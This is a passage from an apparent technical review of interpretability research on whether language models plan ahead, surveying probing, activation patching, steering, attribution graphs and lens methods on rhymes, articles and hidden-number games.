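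The dataset also includes activations from partway through responses, a few tokens before the animal or the chosen option appears. By then the model may have written most of its explanation. Including these cases probably makes the probe scores higher than they would be using only activations from the end of the prompt.

Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the traits, the animal and whether the answer was correct, through the response. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this to mean that the model plans, then concentrates on local wording, then returns to the plan. The dip may not show that the model set the plan aside, because later positions can still use what it computed at the start.

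Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and the chat models' estimates were usually only slightly better. The probes predicted the lengths far better than either. So a model's activations can contain usable information about its coming response that the model doesn't give when asked.

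### What a paragraph break reveals

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a model's activations at the paragraph break before it. They generated up to a million texts with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and turned its activations back into words in two ways. The first used a linear map from the activations to a summary vector, which a separate program could expand into text. The second transplanted the activations into a run of the same model whose only input was a paragraph break, and let it generate text from there.

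They then measured how similar each reconstruction was to the real paragraph, on a scale where a blank prompt scored 0.20. They also used a language model to judge whether the two texts shared details with some supporting facts.

| Source of the reconstruction | Similarity to the real paragraph | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanted activations | 0.43 | 15% |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 | 17% |
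| Linear map from activations | 0.55 | 3% |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 | 79% |

The linear map matched the general subject at least loosely in 76% of cases, but it rarely recovered details. This is roughly what we would expect if the activations encoded the document's topic and little about the particular paragraph. The experiment lacks a useful baseline, a predictor that sees only the previous paragraph. In an article about volcanoes, the next paragraph will probably be about volcanoes too, whether or not the model has planned it.

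A second experiment avoids some of this problem by having a model write one paragraph on each of two unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted Gemma-2-9B's activations from tokens around the paragraph break and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 for activations from before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Information about the next topic seems to reach the current position only when the model is about to write about it.

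The model may still have represented the second topic earlier, because the transplant copies one position at a time and would miss anything stored elsewhere. The researchers also tried to predict an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt. The predicted outline matched the text's general subject in just over half of cases, but shared even minimal detail with it in only 24%.

### How far ahead the information reaches

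The planning horizon, or how far ahead a model's activations carry information, seems to depend heavily on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured it without training a probe to predict an answer. They compressed all the activations from a prompt into one of 256 labels, and the model's final state at each later token into one of 64. They then calculated the mutual information between the two labels A and B:

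I(A; B) = Σ p(a,b) log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Mutual information is zero when knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. It also avoids a problem with raw accuracy. If a model always gives the same answer, a probe will predict that answer perfectly, but the mutual information will be zero because the answer never varies.

In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about later tokens fell quickly with distance, and ten tokens ahead it was about a fifth of its value for the next token. In a second task, the model was given a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. The information stayed high along the whole route.

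On short routes, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also note that the later point may be less uncertain. The design of the puzzles supports this simpler explanation, because at least four connections lead out of the start but only two lead into the goal, which leaves fewer candidates for the second point.

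The compression also discards a lot of information. Reconstructing the prompt's activations from the labels gave an error about 47% of the size of the original activations in the grammar task and 75% in the short route task. A low score could therefore mean that the labels lost the relevant information, so the shape of the decline within one task is more trustworthy than any comparison between tasks.

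How far ahead a model plans may also change as its response gets longer. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults, at temperature 0. They repeated this with 69 different starting heights. They used the model's activations at each comma to predict the number eight tokens later, which is the third guess ahead.

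The formula fit less well early in the sequence, but R², the share of variation in the later number that the formula accounts for, eventually rose to nearly 0.8 in Llama and close to 1.0 in Qwen. Yan and colleagues argue that a model's first plans are uncertain because a human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar to it, and that the plan stabilises as the model's own text makes the context more familiar.

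The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each linear formula could use more than 3,500 activation values to fit 69 numbers, which is enough inputs to fit even random data perfectly. The researchers used a penalty that limits this, but they describe no test on held-out sequences. Models at temperature 0 also tend to fall into repeating patterns, and once that happens, the third number ahead may already be in the text. A predictor given only the earlier numbers would show how much of the rise this repetition explains.

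Their second experiment gave mixed results. The models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and then a list of 64 numbers they had generated themselves. If the theory is right, the first new number should be less biased in the second case. In that case, Llama's first number was clearly less biased when the true average was 50, 10 or 0, but further off when it was 30 or −30. For Qwen, none of the differences between the two cases was statistically significant.

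### Readable information that is not a choice

The route-finding puzzles also show why information about an answer is different from a commitment to it. Each puzzle had two correct routes with no intermediate points in common, and at least one dead end of the same length. For the puzzles the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues searched the prompt's activations for information about the correct route it had not written. The activations carried 7.6 times as much information about this unused route as about a dead end when routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were longer.

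So a model can represent an answer before it writes anything and then never give that answer. A "7" that a probe can read after "DONE" could likewise be one of several candidates, or a number that the model associates with guessing games. Even a probe that predicts the answer correctly may be reading information that the model never uses.

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, and better baselines can't rule this out. Researchers have used probes to look for rhyme words in open models before the model writes the line, and for final answers before it begins its written reasoning. In each case, they have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads.

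## Using patching to test whether the early trace is used

Activation patching can show whether a model uses the rhyme information that a probe finds before the model has written the line.

### Swapping one activation for another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general procedure. For a rhyming couplet, it works like this:

1. Write two first lines that are identical except for the last word, such as "fright" in one and "fear" in the other.
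2. Run the model on the "fear" prompt, the contrasting run, and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, the clean run, but at one position and one layer replace the residual stream vector with the one saved from the same place in the contrasting run.
4. Let the model finish the couplet many times, and count how often the second line rhymes with "fear".
5. Repeat this for every layer, and then for other positions.

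What the swap tests depends on the prompts. Both vectors contain whatever the two prompts share, so swapping them changes only what differs. "Fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same thing, so this swap mostly changes the sound.

For one-word answers, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the outcome by the difference between the model's scores for the two candidates, because it can show small effects. When the rhyme is several words away, counting the finished lines that end with the new rhyme is more practical, but the count may miss a swap that makes that rhyme only slightly more likely.

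Two controls are especially useful. Replacing a vector with itself checks the software, because the output should not change. Replacing it with zeros, or with a vector from an unrelated sentence, tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

In the secret-number game, a researcher could find two orderings of the list that lead the model to reveal different numbers, then swap the activations at "DONE" between the two runs. If each run then revealed the other's number, even though its own list was unchanged, the later answer would depend on something in the state at "DONE".

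### What a positive or a null result means

If the swap produces rhymes with "fear", the location of the swap determines whether this is evidence of a plan. Swapping the vector at the word "fright" in the first layer is practically the same as retyping the word, so the rhyme should change even without a plan. A swap at the line break is more informative because the token there is the same in both prompts, so any difference in its vector must come from the model's processing of the earlier words.

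A positive result applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and it may depend on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric or corruption method can change the conclusions. It also gives tentative evidence that some methods push a model outside its normal behaviour.

Null results are harder to interpret. Suppose both the rhyme word and the line break encode the sound of "fright", and the later layers can use either. Swapping one leaves the other copy intact, so the second line may still rhyme with "fright". Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. If the model needs both copies to agree, as in an AND gate, a single swap may spoil the old rhyme without producing the new one. Counting lost rhymes as well as new ones helps detect this second case.

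Redundancy of this kind seems to be common, at least for facts. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the real name for the model to answer "German", while the other layers up to that point received activations from a different name. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a second set of layers also worked in more than 80% of cases. It is unclear whether the models use these second sets when nobody intervenes.

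If patching the vector at one position and layer doesn't change the answer, that vector alone doesn't control it. Patching every layer at that position is a stronger test, but the information could still be spread over several positions.

### Probing for a rhyme at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probing and patching on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They had Claude write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the resulting couplets to predict the model's rhyming word from earlier activations, and tested the probes on the other 200.

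As a comparison, they trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, about the distance from the line break to the rhyme. Those probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the probes at the rhyme word and at the line break did much better than that, and also better than probes at the first words of the second line.

The gap between the line break and the first word after it grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, the gap was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

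This doesn't yet show that the models had planned a word, because the first line already determines the rhyme sound, and a probe can often predict the word from that sound. If the model attends to "fright" at the line break, the vector there will contain information about the sound, whether or not the model uses it later. Ma and Rui raise this possibility themselves.

### Patching the line break

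They then swapped activations using five pairs of words with similar meanings: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. As printed, each prompt also contains the first three words of the second line. In one successful swap, a line that should have rhymed with "grief" became "as though the sky had lost its rain", which rhymes with "pain".

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, swapping the vector at the rhyme word often changed the rhyme when done in early layers, but much less often from around layer 30. At about the same depth, swapping the vector at the line break began to change the rhyme. This effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions had the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because control of the rhyme passes from the rhyme word to the line break.

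They found no such handoff in any other model. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, swaps at the rhyme word worked at every layer, while swaps at the line break had almost no effect. The pattern was the same when they swapped all the layers at one position together:

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the rhyme word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
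| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The probes found the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models too, but those models don't seem to use the information at that position. This is probably the clearest example so far of why a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model uses the information.

The size of the Gemma effect is uncertain. Each figure comes from five prompt pairs with 20 draws each, and draws from the same pair are not independent evidence about other couplets. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another. Ma and Rui account for this by resampling whole pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Reporting the best of 62 layers also inflates the result a little, but swapping all layers at once, which doesn't require choosing a layer, gave a similar figure.

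The effect itself is unlikely to be an accident. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering, using ten rhyme sounds and far more prompts. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85–95% of the time. Replacing the vector with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme. They ran those two controls only at the rhyme word, but swapping the comma just before the line break also had almost no effect.

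### Five attention heads

Each attention layer has many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Ma and Rui looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Swapping the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each one attended from the line break to the rhyme word, and swapped the top few together. Swapping three still had almost no effect, but swapping five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

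Those heads might also have carried other differences between the two runs, so Ma and Rui isolated the effect of the rhyme word. They first ran the clean prompt with only the rhyme word's vector replaced and saved each head's output at the line break. They then ran the clean prompt again and inserted only those saved outputs. With the outputs of the five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% from swapping the whole vector. With so few prompts, the true share could be well below 90%, or the five heads could account for the whole effect.

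Random sets of heads had no effect, and adding more heads to the five eventually lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen. General disturbance from swapping several heads is therefore a poor explanation for the five heads' effect. Swapping a single head had no effect because the heads are redundant, and the other four still brought the original rhyme to the line break. A study that tested only single heads would have missed the mechanism.

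### A null result in a smaller model

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a similar test on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems whose third lines ended in different rhymes. Swapping the activations at every layer at the line break produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 fourth lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without a swap. That difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

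The swap did affect the next word, but not the rhyme. The new line opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without the swap. The two line-break vectors also differed measurably, so the model had encoded something about the word before the break. Jacopin describes a plan at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted. That seems right, partly because this model produced the expected rhyme in only 28% of lines even without a swap, which left few rhymes to redirect.

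### Looking back at the text

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to get the rhyme from the position of "fright" each time a later word depends on it. This is closer to regeneration than to a stored plan. Because "fright" is already in the text, the model can work out a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, without having chosen between "night" and "light" earlier.

A stored plan should still affect what the model writes when the original word is no longer available or conflicts with the plan. Gemma-3-27B passes part of this test, because a conflicting vector at the rhyme word has little effect after about layer 30.

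But patching can't completely rule out a plan in the other models. By the late layers, the vector at "fright" may contain more than the word itself, such as candidate rhymes. Swapping that vector replaces the word and any candidates together, so it can't show which the model was using.

The evidence from Gemma-3-27B also doesn't show that the model has committed to a particular word. Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with the new word as a success, so the activations at the line break may encode only a sound. The first line determines that sound, so it will be the same in every run on the same text. Researchers at Anthropic have reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans particular words. A secret number would have to be more like a particular word than a sound, because the text allows several numbers.

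### Steering rhymes and answers

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents something about a word before reaching it, from backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to that word.

They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer from one sound to another, they averaged the activations at one position over the lines for each sound, subtracted the first average from the second, and multiplied the result by m = 1.5, giving v = m(h̄₂ − h̄₁). They then added v at that position and let the model write the next line. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

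To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. For example, the model might complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick". In every model, the completions had the original rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one, so steering had also changed words before the last one. In one example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed a line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

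The averages may also include some subject matter, since poems that rhyme on "night" tend to be about different things than poems that rhyme on "pain". This difference in subject could affect the middle of a line even if the model has not planned its ending.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among the models they tested. Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in only one model. Their results agree fairly well, and they disagree mostly about what counts as a plan. Steering the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, where it may do little more than change the network's representation of how the word sounds. A model that attends back to the word would then produce the new rhyme without storing a plan anywhere else.

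Model size doesn't fully explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B can be steered there, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B didn't respond to patching. A model with a null result at the line break may still look ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features in Qwen3 8B and 14B changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did.

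Maar and colleagues also blocked later positions in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. So although changing the information at the line break can redirect the rhyme, as Ma and Rui showed, the model can rhyme without that information if it can still attend to the rhyme word.

The steering mostly affected the rhyme sound rather than the specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability of the intended word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

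### Steering the answer to a question

The same researchers tested pairs of answers whose nouns take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". They steered each model near the end of the question, before it had written anything. In all 23 models this made the intended noun more common, and it also shifted the choice between "a" and "an". Since the article comes before the noun, some information about the noun must already have influenced the article.

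When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering the model toward the other noun produced that other noun much less often than questions that suggested it did. Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is probably spread across several positions and layers, so changing one vector leaves much of it intact.

In a harder test, Gemma-3-27B answered questions such as how many keys are left if 4 of 7 are lost. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. On this question, steering towards "1" produced "is" 93% of the time and the wrong answer "1" 58% of the time. Writing "is" into the prompt never produced "1", so the steering had changed more than the verb.

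This example is unusually favourable. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. Steering the opposite way changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the answer to 3. We would expect this if the steering direction mostly encoded singular or plural and carried little information about the number itself.

### Keeping two answers usable

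A model may represent several possible answers at once, while something else selects which one it gives. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tested this with questions that name two countries, such as France and Germany, and ask for the capital of the first or the second. The prompt doesn't give either capital. If the model works out both, changing the selection should be enough to change the answer, but if it works out only the requested one, it has no second capital to select.

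In the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, Wei and colleagues fitted linear readouts for the two countries, the two capitals and which country the question asks about. They then changed only the component for which country was requested, at layer 26 and at the end of the question. The readouts for the countries and capitals stayed about the same, but the scores shifted towards the other capital. This shift was larger than the shift from any control edit on 37 of 40 new questions in one group and all 44 in another.

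The model may not use a capital even when it is readable, so they added a stricter test. They made two copies of the altered state and let each continue for at least one layer. Then they set the selection to the first country in one copy and the second country in the other, changing only that component. A question passed only if the copies gave the two different capitals and several controls didn't. At layers 27, 28 and 29, 60% to 70% of the first group passed, as did 73% to 77% of the second.

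Over these few layers, then, the model often had both capitals ready to use. To show that a number readable after "DONE" was the model's choice and not just a candidate, a researcher would also have to find what selects it. The capitals experiment doesn't show that a model can keep two candidates over several turns, because its results all come from the last position before the answer.

An edit much earlier in the network had a different effect. When Wei and colleagues changed the vector at the word "first" or "second" in the first layer, the answer changed, but restoring the original selection at layers 15 to 19 brought the original answer back for at most 2 of 40 questions in one group and 1 of 44 in the other. The early edit may have changed which capital the model worked out, rather than which of two it selected.

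No instruction-tuned model reached the two-copy test. Qwen had no layer where the edit met the criteria, and Llama had only two of the three suitable later layers the rules required. Gemma came closest. It needed at least 32 of 52 questions to pass at each of three layers in both groups, but in the second group only 31, 31 and 29 passed. These models may still select between answers in some way that the linear readouts didn't capture.

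## Tracing and reading a planned word inside the model

In open models, patching and steering at the line break mostly changed the sound of the rhyme, not the particular word. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for particular planned words in Claude by tracing which internal features feed into the output and, more recently, by translating activations into words.

### Building an attribution graph

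Besides attention, each transformer layer has a second part, the MLP, which processes every position separately. Its units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers build a replacement model, in which a separately trained network called a transcoder stands in for each MLP. From the MLP's input h, the transcoder computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

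and then estimates the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is a feature. Training pushes most entries to zero on any given text, in the hope that each remaining one stands for a single concept, such as accountants.

The researchers then build and test a graph for one prompt:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active at each position.
2. For each pair of features, calculate how much the earlier one directly raises the later one. If a "financial records" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to an "accountant" feature, the contribution is 2.
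3. Keep the features that matter most for the output, label each one from the texts that activate it most strongly, and group similar ones.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress a feature or insert one that was absent, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph is incomplete. A transcoder only approximates its MLP, and its error enters the graph without a label. People also choose the labels, and a feature may respond to more than its label describes.

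Attention is a bigger gap. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the calculated contributions are exact only if the attention patterns and normalisation factors stay fixed. So a graph can show that information came from the rhyme word, but not why the model attended to that word. This matters for poetry because in Gemma-3-27B a handful of attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break.

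### "Rabbit" and "habit"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known use of the method, in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

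When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the line end in a different word by suppressing the planned word's features and inserting features for another word. This worked only at the line break, so a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", so the features must distinguish words and not just sounds. The earlier words also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", so the planned ending affected the words leading up to it. Most evidence from open models is weaker on both points.

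Still, the model's state at the line break looks more like a ranked shortlist than a single fixed choice. The model writes "rabbit" by default and "habit" when "rabbit" is removed. The first line also strongly favours "rabbit" because it mentions a carrot. The experiment therefore shows that a model can prepare a particular word, but not that it can privately pick one of several equally good words and stick to it.

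### Planning the word after next

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and influences the words it writes beforehand (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If that representation later causes the model to write "Austin", that is forward planning. It probably isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

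The main test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", so the article again depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. All five models were good at producing "a" where it was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had worked out the answer. In a similar test with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, yet still write "there are 1 dog".

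The attribution graphs for the largest model contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these planning features in two ways:

- Where a model had succeeded, they set the features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where that article was "an".
- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

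The asymmetry makes sense because "a" is much more common than "an" in English, and a model can write it by default. It needs information about the noun mainly when the default is wrong.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the direction for "an", so boosting one raises the other without any planning. They boosted the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as good. Much of the influence therefore normally passes through other features, as the graphs suggest.

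These plans extend only as far as the word after next. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen induced more planning by steering the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, and this effect grew with model size. The models' ability to reach the chosen word developed faster than their ability to prepare a suitable context for it.

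### Planning or improvising?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a stricter test that works on many kinds of text. A feature at an early position counts as planning for a later word if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** when the feature's direction is converted into scores for words, the later word is near the top.
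- **Precursor influence:** subtracting that direction at the early position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

A feature that encodes the later word but affects it only at the last moment counts as improvisation. A case is classed as "can't say" if the later word already appears in the prompt or if steering produces nonsense.

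Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues about sound seemed to combine with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". A good rhyme is therefore not evidence of a plan, since a model can finish this couplet acceptably without planning the ending.

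The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, a function had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just after the function's description, a feature already promoted "sort", although the next word was "digits". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started with a different variable, never wrote "sort" and failed the task.

Another of their examples is less convincing. When the model was writing a formula for tetrahedral numbers (the numbers of balls in triangular pyramids), the researchers traced a plan to write the "2" in (n+2) back to the word "find", near the start of the prompt. But the model's state at "find" can't depend on later words, and the request presumably says "find" before it says which number to find, so a feature there could hardly be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it may have disturbed the answer in some other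 way, which suggests that the criteria can give false positives.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the chat-trained Gemma with its base version. On problems the chat version could solve, the base model did well when the solution involved improvisation but worse when it involved planning. They conclude that chat training refines planning that the base model already does.

These criteria don't suit secret choices. Suppose a model stored a 7 when it wrote "DONE". Removing the 7 would change the later answer, but the model would still write "DONE" and might answer the next few questions the same way. The stored number would therefore fail both the precursor test and Hanna and Ameisen's requirement of backward planning. A model can hold a secret without planning in either sense, so finding no planning doesn't show that it holds no secret.

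### Describing an activation in prose

An attribution graph takes a lot of work to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a method that turns an activation directly into a paragraph of text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

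‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The trained systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The descriptions still contain made-up claims, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

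On the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, the method produced a description at the line break that repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the verse. The description also mentioned a white jacket and painting in the summer, which have nothing to do with the prompt.

The verbalizer is a capable language model, which raises the same problem as transplanting an activation into a second run. If the activation encodes a carrot, a rhyming couplet and the sound of "grab it", the verbalizer may infer "rabbit" from those clues. So the researchers tested whether changing the description could change the poem. In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, at the line break only.

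With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, and one line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a line that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat.

This shows that information at the line break can determine the last word of the line. But "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the intervention was strong enough to override the rhyme. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what the model would have done on its own than the Haiku experiment, where suppressing one candidate led the model to use another it had already represented.

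### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is the readout that showed "nine" and "seven" while Claude copied a sentence, and "Soccer" just before it named a sport. It measures which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

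J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at position t would change the final-layer vector at the same or a later position t′. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage and keeps a direction's general tendency to make the model produce certain words.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual conversion into word scores, W_U:

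lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The lens outputs a ranked list of tokens. Unlike a probe, it needs no examples labelled with the right answer, so it can't score well by learning that people and models often pick the number 7. However, it can still show a word that is related to the text but that the model hasn't planned to write.

Each token also has its own direction, so the researchers can swap the coordinates of two specific tokens. Suppose an activation has a "Soccer" coordinate of 5 and a "Rugby" coordinate of 1. The researchers exchange the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The new activation is h + V(σ(c) − c), where h is the original activation, the columns of V are the two directions, c contains the two coordinates, and σ exchanges them.

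This is the swap that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 say it had been thinking of rugby. The researchers repeated it for 14 categories, always swapping in an item that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. They also split a fuller representation of each item into the part that a few lens directions could express and the remainder. The lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

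So the lens finds a small part of the activation that strongly affects what the model reports. But the reading comes from just before the report, so it can't show when the model chose the sport.

The lens also showed a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, before Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap again changed the word but kept the rhyme sound. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the whole line changes, but in the printed example only the last two words do.

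### How much of this is built in?

The researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on the model's output, so it is not very surprising that changing them changes the output. Gurnee and colleagues themselves expect some such relationship by construction. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar point in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, noting that the whole analysis rests on reportability. He is criticizing the paper's claims about consciousness, but the worry also applies to the sport experiment.

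The worry is weaker when the swapped word is not the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated intermediate step made the matching new answer the most likely in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5. The lens can therefore find information the model uses to work out an answer, as well as words it is about to write.

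Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that his group replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 passages. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's models or on a large computation. Nanda found the swaps of unspoken steps and the "fight" to "light" change persuasive.

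He trusts the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He expects false positives, and expects errors to matter more in swaps than in readings. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. In those cases, the two words may simply share a general direction, such as "Frenchness", without the model reasoning from one to the other.

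Hoel also disputes the claim that the lens reveals a distinct middle band of layers that holds this kind of content. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he found no clear three-part structure when Anthropic's published code was applied to open models. The swap results don't depend on such a structure, but anyone who reads only the middle layers of another model may miss the content they are looking for.

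### Holding a supplied concept

Other experiments with the lens are closer to keeping a secret, because the model has to hold something in mind while it writes about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. In the last layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write.

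Here the user supplied the concept, so the model could look back at the words "citrus fruits" at any time. The experiment shows that a concept unrelated to the current sentence can stay readable inside the model while it writes that sentence, but not that the model can keep a concept that isn't in the text.

A good part of the effect seems to be ordinary priming rather than a response to the instruction to concentrate. In later tests, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the readout almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference compared with mentioning it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant did lower the rate, so the model has some control.

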